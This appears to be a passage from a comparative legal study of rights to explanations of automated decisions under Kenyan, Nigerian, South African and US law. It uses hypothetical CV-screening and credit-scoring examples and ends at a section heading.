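The ODPC and the ministry responsible for digital policy have begun reviewing the Act. *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019* (Gichana, 2025) describes a draft amendment bill from the Data Privacy and Governance Society of Kenya that would list protection from automated decisions among the explicit rights of data subjects. The bill was still a draft in May 2025, and Parliament does not appear to have passed it since.

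Gichana argues that the Act refers to this protection without formally recognising it as an enforceable right. That seems too pessimistic, because section 35 itself gives every data subject "a right", and the ODPC can investigate complaints about infringements of any right under the Act. The amendment could still help in practice. Controllers must tell people about the rights listed in section 26 before collecting their data. If the protection were added to that list, a lender would have to mention it to every applicant in advance, and more of them would know what to ask for after a refusal.

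Gichana writes that the draft would also allow any person or organisation to complain, and worries about frivolous or malicious complaints. The change could be useful for automated decisions, because a consumer group could challenge a lender's scoring without first finding a refused applicant who knew that a program had decided her case. But as Gichana describes it, the draft would not add a right to an explanation to section 35. Applicants would still depend on regulation 22, with its narrow definition of an automated decision, for an explanation.

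## Nigeria

The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (Federal Republic of Nigeria, 2023) gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions, but it does not expressly require controllers to give reasons for them. Like Kenya's Act, it omits the words "logic involved". Kenya's government later restored them by regulation, but nobody has done so in Nigeria. A refused applicant's claim to an explanation therefore depends largely on whether a right to contest a decision includes a right to know why the controller made it.

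### Section 37

Section 37 gives people the same right as Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. It has nearly the same exceptions, for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require "explicit" consent, but consent must be specific, informed and unambiguous, and silence does not count.

Under section 37(3), the controller must take "suitable measures" to protect the person, including rights to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In the GDPR, these three rights apply when the controller relies on a contract or on consent. The Nigerian subsection has no such limit, so it seems to cover decisions authorised by law as well. Unlike the Kenyan Act, it does not require the controller to notify the person in writing after an automated decision.

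Section 65 creates another difficulty by defining "automated decision-making" as a decision taken "without any human involvement". The Act's rules on notice and access use that term, so a company could argue, as in Kenya, that one click by an employee takes a decision outside those rules. A token click may not matter under section 37(1), which uses the GDPR's wording, "based solely on automated processing", although the section's heading uses the defined term. Kenya's similar definition is in a regulation, which a court could set aside for narrowing Kenya's Act. Nigeria's definition is in the Act itself, so to reject the company's argument a court would have to interpret "involvement" as real involvement.

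### Six missing words

Section 27 lists what a controller must tell people before it collects their data, and section 34 lists what they can obtain on request. Both follow the GDPR closely on automated decisions, except for one phrase.

| Information about automated decisions | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Nigeria, notice (section 27) | Nigeria, access (section 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they exist, including profiling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
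| "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes | No | No |
| Their significance and envisaged consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right to challenge them | No | Yes | No |

*Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025), an article by the law firm Templars, notes that no Nigerian statute deals primarily with AI hiring tools, so candidates have to rely on data protection law. Suppose an employer's program reads CVs and rejects everyone with less than two years' experience. One candidate has three years' experience from two jobs, but the program can't read the dates of the first job and credits her with only 14 months. She receives an email telling her that she was unsuccessful.

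Sections 27 and 34 entitle her to know that software screens applications and that candidates who fail are not interviewed, but do not expressly entitle her to know about the two-year rule. She can also ask for a copy of her personal data and have any errors corrected. The copy should include the 14-month figure if the employer has kept it, and this might be enough for her to discover the mistake. But if the record has fifty entries, she will not be able to tell from it which one lost her the interview.

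### What the 2025 Directive adds

The regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), issued detailed rules under the Act in March 2025. NDPC's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025) does not add the missing phrase. Its list of information for data subjects includes "the means of processing" but does not mention automated decisions.

Article 42, on data ethics, comes closer. Under it, controllers should disclose the capabilities of their technology, particularly the use of algorithms for profiling, as well as the risks and how they reduce them. An employer could do this with a limited procedural explanation of the system, such as telling candidates that an algorithm assesses their CVs and sometimes misreads them.

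Schedule 1 of the Directive offers the candidate more. It defines transparent processing as "due disclosure of all material facts" that may help the data subject and the Commission to make informed decisions. The two-year rule is surely a material fact for a candidate deciding whether to contest her rejection. However, the Schedule calls for controllers to disclose these facts in their internal records of processing. For what the person herself receives, it refers to sections 27 and 34, so the gap in the Act remains.

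The Directive also requires consent before any solely automated decision with serious effects. This conflicts with the Act, which also allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or a written law. The Act prevails under Article 3(2) of the Directive. An employer that relies on consent must give candidates enough information to make an informed choice, and must ensure that refusing does not harm their rights and interests. Before agreeing, a candidate could reasonably ask what the program looks for. The answer would describe the system in general, because the program would not yet have processed her CV.

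Most of the Directive's other requirements concern documents for the regulator. Controllers must carry out an impact assessment for profiling and for automated decisions with serious effects, and file it with the Commission before they start. In the assessment template, they must state whether software or people will process the data, what risks this creates and whether the results could harm particular people. The template does not require them to describe how the system reaches a decision or how they would explain one to the person affected.

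Article 43 adds duties for emerging technologies, including AI. The controller must document and file the technical and organisational limits within which a tool will operate, taking account of the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It must consider testing the tool where it can do little harm, check for "disparate outcomes" (the Directive's term for adverse effects of an otherwise appropriate task), and adjust and retest the tool until the results are satisfactory. If the risks remain too high, it must abandon the tool.

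This kind of testing could help our candidate more than an explanation would. If the employer ran the program on a few hundred CVs and compared the results with a recruiter's, it would probably notice that the program misses some dates. But she couldn't know whether the employer had run such a test. The Commission may not know either. Controllers have to include the results of their impact assessments in their audit filings, but in October 2026, EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level* reported that audit filings and registrations for the year had fallen far short of what the Commission expected.

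### The Directive's legal force

Section 61 of the Act lets the Commission make regulations to protect data subjects. Section 62 lets it issue directives, codes and guidelines, but mainly about its own conduct and operations. The Directive relies on both sections and on a general power in section 6(c) to issue regulations, rules, directives and guidance. Although it is called a directive, the duties it places on employers and lenders fit section 61 better than section 62. Which section applies could matter because the Commission can order compliance and impose penalties for violations of the Act and of "subsidiary legislation" made under it.

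In *Ijege v NDPC*, decided on 22 November 2024, the Federal High Court struck down part of a Commission notice about which organisations must register, because the notice went beyond the definition in section 65. Templars' *Federal High Court Nullifies Parts of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's Guidance* (2024) reports on the case. ITEdgeNews' *Court Backs NDPC, Strengthens Nigeria's Data Protection and Privacy Framework* covers another judgment, in which the same court upheld the Commission's registration powers.

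After *Ijege*, the general consent requirement looks open to challenge because the requirement removes two exceptions that legislators put in the Act. Schedule 1 is easier to defend because it interprets the word "transparent" in section 24. But if the Commission used the Schedule to order the employer in our example to give reasons, the employer could object that the Act lists what people must be told about automated decisions and does not include reasons.

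### From contesting to knowing why

The CJEU reasoned in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person cannot properly contest a decision she does not understand. A Nigerian court could find this persuasive, but it would have to go further than the CJEU, which used the right to contest to interpret words already in Article 15 of the GDPR. Nigerian law does not contain those words, so a court would need to base the duty to explain on some other provision.

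Section 37(3) is the most likely basis for a duty to explain individual decisions. It requires "suitable measures" and introduces the three rights with the word "including", so the list is open. A court could hold that telling someone why she was rejected is another suitable measure, because her right to contest the decision is of little use without the reasons. Section 27 supports this reading, since its drafters added a duty to tell people that they can challenge automated decisions, which suggests that they expected people to do so. Section 24 also imposes a duty of care on controllers that applies despite anything to the contrary in the Act.

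The employer would reply that the omission was deliberate. The drafters evidently worked from the GDPR, and they left the same six words out of two sections while keeping the words on either side, which is hard to explain as carelessness. The drafters also required reasons elsewhere, since section 47 makes the Commission specify which provisions it is satisfied a company has violated when it issues a compliance order against that company. The Act puts no similar duty on a company that rejects a person. It also has no rule for weighing an explanation against trade secrets, which one might expect if legislators had meant to require explanations.

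The employer could add that people can contest a decision without being given reasons. Our candidate can ask a recruiter to look at her application afresh, and anyone who reads her CV properly will see that she has worked for three years. This is a good answer for a two-page CV, but it is less convincing for a credit score based on hundreds of entries, where the reviewer may also miss the mistake. Even with the CV, a busy recruiter might look only at the 14 months shown on the screen and confirm the rejection.

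| Stage | If the Act's silence means no duty | If contesting requires reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | Notice that software can reject her | The same |
| On an access request | A copy of her data | The same |
| When she contests | A new look by a recruiter | The same, and the rule she failed with the data behind it |
| What she is likely to send | A general defence of her application | Proof of her first job |

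The omission is a strong argument against a general right to learn how the system works, because sections 27 and 34 deal with that kind of information. It is a weaker argument against giving reasons to someone who is contesting her own rejection, because that situation comes under section 37(3), whose wording is open. The argument from contesting therefore supports a narrower right than the European one, limited to people who face a solely automated decision and to what they need to dispute it.

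One sentence would be enough to explain the decision to our candidate: "The program rejected you because it counted 14 months of experience and requires 24." It states the principal reason and implies the counterfactual, that she would have passed with ten more months of experience. She doesn't need to know how the program extracts dates. An employer that scored whole CVs with a neural network might have no such rule to cite.

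She could begin with the standard grievance notice attached to the NDPC Directive. The form has boxes for "Unlawful Automated Processing" and for a lack of transparency, and it gives the employer at most 30 days to deal with the complaint. She should not wait long, because when a proposed contract is not concluded, the Directive requires the controller to destroy the person's data within six months unless it has good reason to keep them for a legal claim. If the employer ignores her, she can complain to the Commission, which can demand documents and a written statement under oath. The Commission could then discover the two-year rule even if the employer had no duty to tell her about it.

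### No ruling on section 37

No published decision of the Commission or a court seems to have applied section 37 of the Act. An unreported decision may exist, since many High Court judgments go unreported. *Nigeria breaks new ground with first dedicated Privacy Law Report* (Elike, 2026) describes a new electronic series meant to make unreported privacy decisions available.

The nearest case concerns a student, Esther Agboola, whose bank took 11,922.41 naira from her account in April 2025 to repay a loan she never took out. The debit came through the Global Standing Instruction, a central bank scheme that lets a lender recover an overdue loan from any account linked to the borrower's identification number. According to Techpoint Africa's *A Lagos high court ruling puts Nigeria's automated loan recovery process on trial* (2026), banks must honour every such instruction or pay a fine of 100,000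 naira, so they cannot first check whether it is genuine.

The High Court of Lagos State ruled for Agboola on 12 February 2026 and awarded her 2 million naira in damages. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the judge found the processing unfair partly because she had received no "prior notice, explanation or opportunity to challenge the alleged loan" before the debit. The bank could produce neither a loan agreement nor a signed authorisation.

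The court did not treat the debit as a solely automated decision, although it looks very much like one. Osun Defender's *Court Fines Fidelity Bank For Deducting COVID-19 Loan From Customer's Bank Account* quotes the issues the judge set out, which were privacy under section 37 of the Constitution and fairness, accuracy and lawfulness under sections 24 and 25 of the Act. The judgment shows that a court can count a missing explanation against a controller without relying on section 37 of the Act. Our candidate could make the same argument, but it would be weaker because Agboola had no reason to expect the debit, while a candidate whom the employer has told about automated screening can expect that it may reject her.

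Agboola needed procedural facts: which lender claimed the money, for which loan, and based on which signed document. Like the drivers Uber suspected of fraud, she had little use for a counterfactual explanation.

Two other rulings affect how someone could bring a claim under section 37. Mondaq's *A data privacy breach is now enforceable as a constitutional right* discusses *Bonje v Guaranty Trust Bank*, in which the High Court of Lagos State held that rights under the Act fall within the constitutional right to privacy. A rejected candidate could therefore present her claim as a breach of a fundamental right, which a court may interpret more generously than an ordinary statutory duty. Nairametrics' *Court orders GTCO to stop sending messages to non customer* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Federal High Court ordered a financial group to reveal where it had obtained the data of a man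 who was not its customer. Courts will evidently order disclosure, but this order concerned the source of a person's data, which section 34 expressly lists, and the section does not list the reasons for a decision.

Without a ruling on section 37, employers and lenders cannot be sure whether they owe reasons to someone who contests a decision, how much human involvement takes a decision outside the section, or whether the Directive's consent rule is valid. The Commission may act before a court does. *NDPC Eyes Data Law Amendment To Address AI, Privacy Concerns* (Ojuokaiye, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to seek a review of the Act. *NDPC drafts new privacy rules for financial, telecom, hospitality sectors* (Nnamani, 2026) reports that it has developed rules for three industries, including finance. Rules for finance could require lenders to explain refusals, but would face the same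 challenge as the Directive. That challenge would fail if legislators put the six missing words back into sections 27 and 34.

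## South Africa

South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA) links the right to contest a decision to a right to know the reasons for it, a link that a refused applicant in Nigeria has to argue for. Under section 71(3), in force since July 2020, a company that relies on an exception for contracts may have to give the person "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of the processing to let her make representations (put her side of the case).

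### The ban on automated profiling decisions

Under section 71(1) of POPIA, a person "may not be subject to" a decision that has legal consequences for her, or affects her to a substantial degree, if it is based solely on automated processing intended to provide a profile of her. A profile might cover, for example, her creditworthiness, performance at work, health or conduct. An automatic refusal based on a credit score clearly falls within the section. A refusal of credit to a small business may also fall within it, because POPIA protects companies too.

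The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply even when no profile is involved. Alkalay argues in *The regulation of automated decision making and profiling* that section 71 does not cover decisions made without a profile, such as a speeding fine based on a camera's measurement of a driver's average speed. The CV program in the Nigerian example is harder to classify because it only counts months of experience, but does so to judge whether someone is fit for a job.

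POPIA does not define "solely". Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, worries that companies will add a token reviewer to avoid the section. This is a real risk, but a South African court would have more freedom to deal with it than a Nigerian court, because Nigeria's definition requires the absence of "any human involvement". The South African court could adopt the European view that a token reviewer does not count as human involvement.

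The Act does not define "substantial degree" either. Alkalay recommends that the Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, consider the cumulative effect of small decisions. That would help people like the Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case, for whom a single ride offer was worth little.

### Contracts, laws and codes of conduct

Section 71(2) lifts the ban for decisions taken in connection with a contract if the company has either met the person's request or taken "appropriate measures" to protect her interests. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be necessary for the contract. Under this section, a lender owes no explanation to an applicant who gets the loan she asked for. If it refuses her, or presumably if it offers her only half the amount, it must take appropriate measures. Section 71(3) specifies two: giving her an opportunity to make representations about the decision,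 and giving her enough information about the system's logic to do so.

This makes the explanation a condition of deciding automatically. If the lender in the earlier example refuses an applicant by formula and tells her nothing, it cannot use the contract exception, and the refusal itself is unlawful unless another exception applies.

The other exception covers decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures. Alkalay applies section 71(3) to these decisions too, but the subsection refers only to the measures in the contract exception. A bank might therefore try to rely on its industry's code instead of explaining the logic behind its decisions.

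The Information Regulator (2022) announced codes for members of the Banking Association South Africa and the Credit Bureau Association, and said that both outline how to protect people's interests in automated decisions. Leipsig (2024) disagrees in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, finding no approved code that settles what the appropriate measures are.

According to the law firm Werksmans, the banking code commits banks to identify their automated decision processes, assess whether they are lawful, implement appropriate safeguards and ensure that people know their rights. But this commitment gives little detail about the safeguards. If a bank relied on it alone, a court could reasonably hold that the exception did not apply and that the bank had to meet section 71(3) like any other lender. Banking Association South Africa's *Annexure C signed attestations of member compliance with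 the code 2025* (2026) includes assurances about automated decision-making, but a bank's statement that it follows the code does not show what the bank tells a refused customer.

### Enough information to argue back

Under section 71(3), a good explanation is one the person can use to make representations. The lender's applicant was 40 points short, with 20 months in her job, a low income and one missed payment on record. The information she needs depends on whether she wants to argue that an entry is wrong, that it is correct but misleading (perhaps she missed the payment because her employer paid her late), or that the scoring rule is unreasonable.

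| What the lender tells her | What she can argue | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| "We consider time in the job, income and missed payments" | She can check her data but does not know what counted against her | Probably not |
| "With 40 months in your job, we would have approved you" | Very little, if she agrees that she has been there for 20 | Probably not |
| "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" | The entry is wrong, or there was a good reason for it | Yes, if that is the entry she disputes |
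| "Your time in the job, missed payment and income counted against you, in that order" | Any of the three is wrong or misleading | Probably |
| The formula and pass mark, with a plain account of both | One missed payment should not cancel out thirty months in a job | Yes |

Both counterfactuals in the table are true, but only one is likely to help her argue. The number of months she would need is useful if she plans to apply again later, but it gives her nothing to dispute now. A lender may therefore fail the South African test if it chooses a counterfactual because it is the smallest change or the easiest one for her to make.

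The lender usually cannot know in advance which entry the applicant would dispute, so the safest course is to tell her all the data that counted against her and roughly how much each item mattered. This combines principal reasons with part of the mechanism, and it fits the statutory words "underlying logic" better than a list of factors alone. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the lender would have to group or select them, and it might leave out the one that is wrong.

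She does not need the full computation unless her argument depends on it. The printed weights of a large neural network would be complete, but they would fail the test because she could not use them to argue anything. A simple but false explanation would fail too. If the lender blamed her income when it had refused the loan because of the missed payment, she would send payslips instead of proof that she had paid.

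POPIA does not specify what the lender must do with her representations, whereas Kenya's Act requires the lender to consider them. A South African lender might read her letter and then confirm the refusal. A court could well hold that the lender must have someone consider her representations, since the opportunity to make them would otherwise be pointless, but POPIA does not expressly give her a human reviewer.

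### Whether this is a right to an explanation

Novazi argues that POPIA contains no explicit right to an explanation. Section 71(3) does not use the word "explanation", and it does not specify whether the company must provide information about the system in general or the particular decision, or whether it must do so before or after deciding. Novazi accepts that a court could infer a right from section 71(3) together with the Act's rules on data quality, record-keeping and notice, but wants Parliament to add an explicit one. Alkalay reads the same subsection as "an undeniable right to explanation" and praises POPIA for including it.

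They disagree less than this suggests, because Novazi also thinks that section 71(3) obliges companies to give clear explanations, and that these should fit the specific decision. The wording supports this, since the representations are "about a decision" and the logic is that of processing "the information relating to him or her". A general description written for all applicants would rarely be enough for one of them to argue about her own refusal. Alkalay's reading is the better one for someone whom a lender refuses under the contract exception, whatever the right is called.

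On a narrow reading, the lender could send our applicant a general account of its scoring and invite her to reply, while on Alkalay's reading she could insist on information about her own score. Novazi's proposed right would go further than either by also covering decisions in which a person took part. If a loan officer genuinely reviewed the score and then refused her, section 71 would give her no rights, but the new right would entitle her to know how the algorithm reached its recommendation. Novazi also wants a definition of meaningful human oversight and regular audits of automated systems.

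Commentators also disagree about whether section 71 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. If it only lets people object, the lender would owe the applicant no explanation until she objected. Novazi prefers to read it as a ban but thinks the wording allows both readings. However, Novazi quotes that wording as "shall have the right not to be subject to", which is the GDPR's phrase. POPIA's wording is "may not be subject to", which Alkalay calls clearly prohibitive. Section 5 of POPIA supports Alkalay's reading because it lists the rights to object separately from the right concerning automated decisions.

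The applicant may still not know that a program refused her. Leipsig finds no express duty to tell people about an automated decision in section 71 or in section 18, which covers notice when a company collects data. This is correct, but a company can hardly give someone the logic of its automated processing without revealing that the processing was automated. In practice, lenders may wait for applicants to ask, and many applicants will not know that they can.

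### The dominant reason for refusing credit

A refused borrower has another right, which applies whether a loan officer or an automated system made the decision. Under section 62(1) of South Africa's *National Credit Act, 2005* (2005), a credit provider must, on request, give a consumer "the dominant reason" in writing for refusing to enter into a credit agreement. The same duty applies when the provider offers a lower credit limit than the consumer asked for, cuts an existing limit, or refuses to raise a limit or renew a credit card.

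The Act requires only one reason, while American lenders usually give several. In the lending example, time in the job counts most against her if the lender compares her with its reference applicant, but the missed payment counts most if it compares her with people near the pass mark. Section 62(1) does not state which comparison to use.

Section 71(3) could entitle her to the other reasons, but only if the decision was solely automated. If a loan officer reviewed it, she might learn only the single reason.

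Calling a reason "dominant" also implies that no other reason mattered more in the model's decision. If the model is a formula that adds up points, the lender can check this once it has chosen a baseline for comparison. In a neural network, the factors interact, so there may be no single dominant one, but the lender would still have to name one. It could avoid this difficulty by writing "your score was too low", but that only restates the refusal.

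### Written reasons from public bodies

The *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* (PAJA) places a broader duty on public bodies to give reasons. If administrative action materially and adversely affects a person's rights and she has not received reasons, section 5 lets her request them within 90 days of when she learned of the action or should have learned of it. The administrator then has 90 days to give her "adequate reasons in writing". The administrator may depart from this duty where that is reasonable and justifiable, but must tell her at once.

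Suppose a benefits agency's program refuses a woman a grant because deposits in her bank account exceed the income limit. The deposits were her brother's repayments of a loan. "The system rejected your application" would tell her how the agency decided but not why. Adequate reasons would presumably include the income limit and the deposits the program counted, so that she could show where the money came from. She should normally have a chance to do this before the refusal, since section 3 of PAJA generally requires notice of the proposed action and a reasonable opportunity to make representations. The Department of Justice's *Reasons*, a public guide to PAJA, traces the duty to give reasons to the Constitution, which makes the administration accountable for how it uses public power.

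If the agency cannot explain its model and so fails to give the woman adequate reasons, PAJA requires a court reviewing the decision to presume that the agency acted without good reason, unless there is proof to the contrary. The court can order the agency to give reasons, or it can set the decision aside. Inventing a reason is also risky, because a court can review a decision taken for an unauthorised reason or because of irrelevant considerations. The agency therefore needs to know what its program actually relied on.

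PAJA applies to private companies only when they exercise a public power or perform a public function under an empowering provision, so it does not require an ordinary lender to give reasons for its decisions.

| | POPIA, section 71(3) | National Credit Act, section 62(1) | PAJA, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | A company or public body using the contract exception | A credit provider | A public body, or a private one exercising public power |
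| Must the decision be solely automated? | Yes, and based on a profile | No | No |
| What the person receives | Enough about the logic to make representations | The dominant reason | Adequate written reasons |
| Must she ask? | The Act does not say so | Yes | Generally yes |

### The regulator and the courts

The scholarship cites no ruling that settles the meaning of section 71. Novazi found no South African case law on what it means to affect someone "to a substantial degree", and none of the South African judgments Novazi cites applies the section. Alkalay, whose research runs to December 2023, found no guidance from the Information Regulator on that test or on "legal consequences". The Regulator's clearest position on automated decisions in this literature is its 2022 statement on the industry codes, which does not specify what an explanation must contain.

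Anyone may complain to the Regulator, which can require a company to report on whether its processing complies with the Act. Knowingly giving a false answer is an offence. The Regulator could therefore obtain the lender's formula and check the explanation against it. It can also order a company to stop processing, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to ten million rand, according to Alkalay. A bank customer may first have to use the complaints procedure in the industry code, because the Regulator can decline to act if she has not.

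The applicant can also sue for damages under section 99 of POPIA without proving that the lender acted intentionally or negligently. One defence is that she consented, which is odd because consent does not make an automated decision lawful under section 71. Another is that compliance was "not reasonably practicable in the circumstances of the particular case". A lender that cannot explain its neural network might try that defence, but it should not succeed easily, since the lender chose to fully automate the decision and could have used a simpler model or had an employee decide.

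## Credit refusal notices and state laws in the United States

A refused borrower can ask for the dominant reason in South Africa, but in the United States she can usually get several, and the rules on how the lender picks them are much more detailed. These rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. They entitle her to the lender's specific principal reasons, whether the lender used a loan officer or a neural network to make the decision.

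Federal law has no equivalent for most other automated decisions. California and Colorado have written rules that also cover jobs, housing and education, and both sets are due to apply from 1 January 2027.

### What the lender has to write

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, ECOA lets it either give its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she has a right to them (Federal Register, 2011). An applicant who is only told of this right and does not ask for the reasons may never learn why the lender refused her.

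Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to say that it refused credit because of its internal standards or policies, or because the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the earlier example could not simply write "you scored 520 and needed 560", although that is true. South Africa's rule does not clearly exclude such an answer.

Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons a lender must give also depend on the stage at which the applicant failed. If the lender refused her on her score, the reasons must be factors in the score. If she passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused her, they must be factors that the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them. If her score fell in a grey band and an officer made the final decision, they must come from both stages. A lender that automatically rejects people who have declared bankruptcy must name the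 bankruptcy as the reason. Lenders cannot give missing information as the reason if they had enough data to decide.

The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. This rule requires the explanation to be faithful to how the lender made the decision, as does the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

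The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. If the lender used a credit score in refusing the applicant, the FCRA requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about her. The lender must still give its principal reasons for the refusal. For example, high card balances may have lowered her score, while the lender refused her mainly because she had been in her job for only a short time. Her letter would need to include both.

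An American lender must pass on the key factors behind a credit score along with the score itself. This partly solves the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the bank had relied on a score that only the bureau could explain. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists other situations that require an FCRA notice, such as a refusal based on what a third party other than a credit bureau reported about the applicant's character or reputation.

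### How the lender chooses the reasons

Both of the commentary's methods for scoring systems compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it become the principal reasons. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants near the pass mark.

The table applies both methods to the lending formula. The averages for people near the pass mark come from the earlier example, and those for all applicants are new.

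| Factor | Our applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 20 months (40 points) | 44 months (88 points) | 48 | 30 months (60 points) | 20 |
| Missed payments | 1 (−60 points) | 0.6 (−36 points) | 24 | 0.5 (−30 points) | 30 |
| Monthly income | €1,200 (60 points) | €1,500 (75 points) | 15 | €1,000 (50 points) | None, 10 ahead |
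| Total score | 520 | 607 | 87 | 560 | 40 |

If the lender compares her with all applicants, the reasons for her refusal are length of employment, payment history and income. If it compares her with the applicants near the pass mark, payment history again comes first and income is no longer on the list. The lender may send either list. It may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison, which is a loose standard when the two approved methods disagree.

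The group near the pass mark seems the better comparison for someone who wants to know why she failed. Its average score is 560, so her shortfalls against it, minus the 10 points by which she is ahead on income, add up to exactly the 40 points she lacked. The comparison with all applicants explains a gap of 87 points, 47 more than she needed to close.

But comparing her with this group can mislead her too. The commentary lets the lender calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so they may change. Suppose the lender recalculates them after a recession, and people near the pass mark now average 45 months in the job, an income of 1,000 euros and one missed payment. Their average score is still 560. She is now level with them on missed payments, ahead on income and 50 points behind on time in the job. Her letter would give length of employment as the only reason,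 even though she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment.

The commentary forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, but this does not help the applicant much, because the method used to identify the reasons determines which ones count as principal. A careful lender could also check which entries, if changed alone, would have reversed the refusal, and add any that the comparison missed.

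Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a notice must give. More than four are unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary, which cites no research for this judgement. Stopping at four does no harm when a formula has three factors, but with a hundred factors, an applicant might be 40 points short because of small deficits on many of them. If the largest four deficits were two points each, a letter listing them would account for only 8 of the 40 points.

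Both methods also assume that the system awards separate points for each factor. A neural network does not, so the lender would have to calculate a substitute, such as Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution.

### What the letter leaves out

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so she cannot learn from "length of employment" that 40 months would have been enough, or that each month adds two points. If a model lowered scores for staying in a job too long, an applicant with six years in hers might even take the same reason to mean that she should stay longer.

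The letter does not have to describe the model, state the pass mark or mention that a program made the decision. Regulation B gives her no right to have a person review the refusal. She can still use the letter to look for mistakes. If it lists "payment history", she could check her credit report and, if the missed payment were an error, have it corrected and apply again. The reasons may also help her recognise discrimination, for instance if she knows that the lender approved men with less time in their jobs.

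### The withdrawn circular on complex algorithms

Some lenders use models that they cannot explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and that a lender broke the law by using an algorithm that left it unable to state its principal reasons. JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* objected that this was nothing new. It said lenders needed guidance on how to comply, especially as the CFPB had acknowledged in 2020 that AI made compliance harder.

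In another circular, issued in 2023, the CFPB addressed the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. It warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason if the real one was different or more specific.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. This probably makes federal enforcement less likely, but it did not change ECOA or Regulation B, and lenders' duties never depended on either circular. In August 2026 the commentary still required accurate reasons and made no exception for complex models, so a lender that could not explain its model would have to persuade a court to create an exception.

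### California: the logic behind an output

California's rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, a general privacy law that borrows the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises what a person can obtain on request from 1 January 2027. The business must tell her the system's specific purpose, how the system processed her information to generate its output, what the decision was, and how the business used the output and will use it in future. The explanation of the processing covers the "parameters" and the output.

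In machine learning, parameters are the numbers inside a model. Our applicant could use the lending formula's three weights and starting figure, but a list of a large neural network's parameters would not help her. A more sensible reading is that the business must identify the criteria and values that shaped her result. This reading is closer to the CJEU's standard than to American credit law, because it requires the business to explain how the system reached the output as well as which factors mattered most.

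The job candidate in the Nigerian example, whose CV the program misread, would be much better off in California. She could ask for the program's output and how the program produced it, which should reveal the mistake. Before using the program, the employer would also have to tell her which categories of information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what part people play in making it.

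The business must usually let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it. A job candidate might have neither option, because there is an exception for systems that only assess ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

The rules cover a business only if it has annual revenue of at least roughly 28 million dollars, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. They also cover only decisions made without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Approving the output without analysing it would therefore not take a decision outside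 the rules. If a recruiter genuinely reviewed the output, however, the rules would not cover the decision, and the candidate would be left in the same gap as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

California counts lending as a significant decision, but most refused borrowers there will probably still depend on Regulation B. The state's privacy act exempts personal information that lenders collect under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and that information includes much of what people put in a loan application. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers some kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

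### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in 2024. It would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions, but it never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and the law faced industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

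On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

Colorado's new law covers more decisions than California's rules because it also applies when a person takes part in the decision. The system's output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If a loan officer reads every file but usually follows the system's score, Colorado's law would cover her refusals, but California's rules and Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not.

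Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The required explanation is procedural, and the legislators dropped the express duty to state principal reasons. They left the details of the disclosure to the state's Attorney General.

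### Principal reasons in Colorado's draft rules

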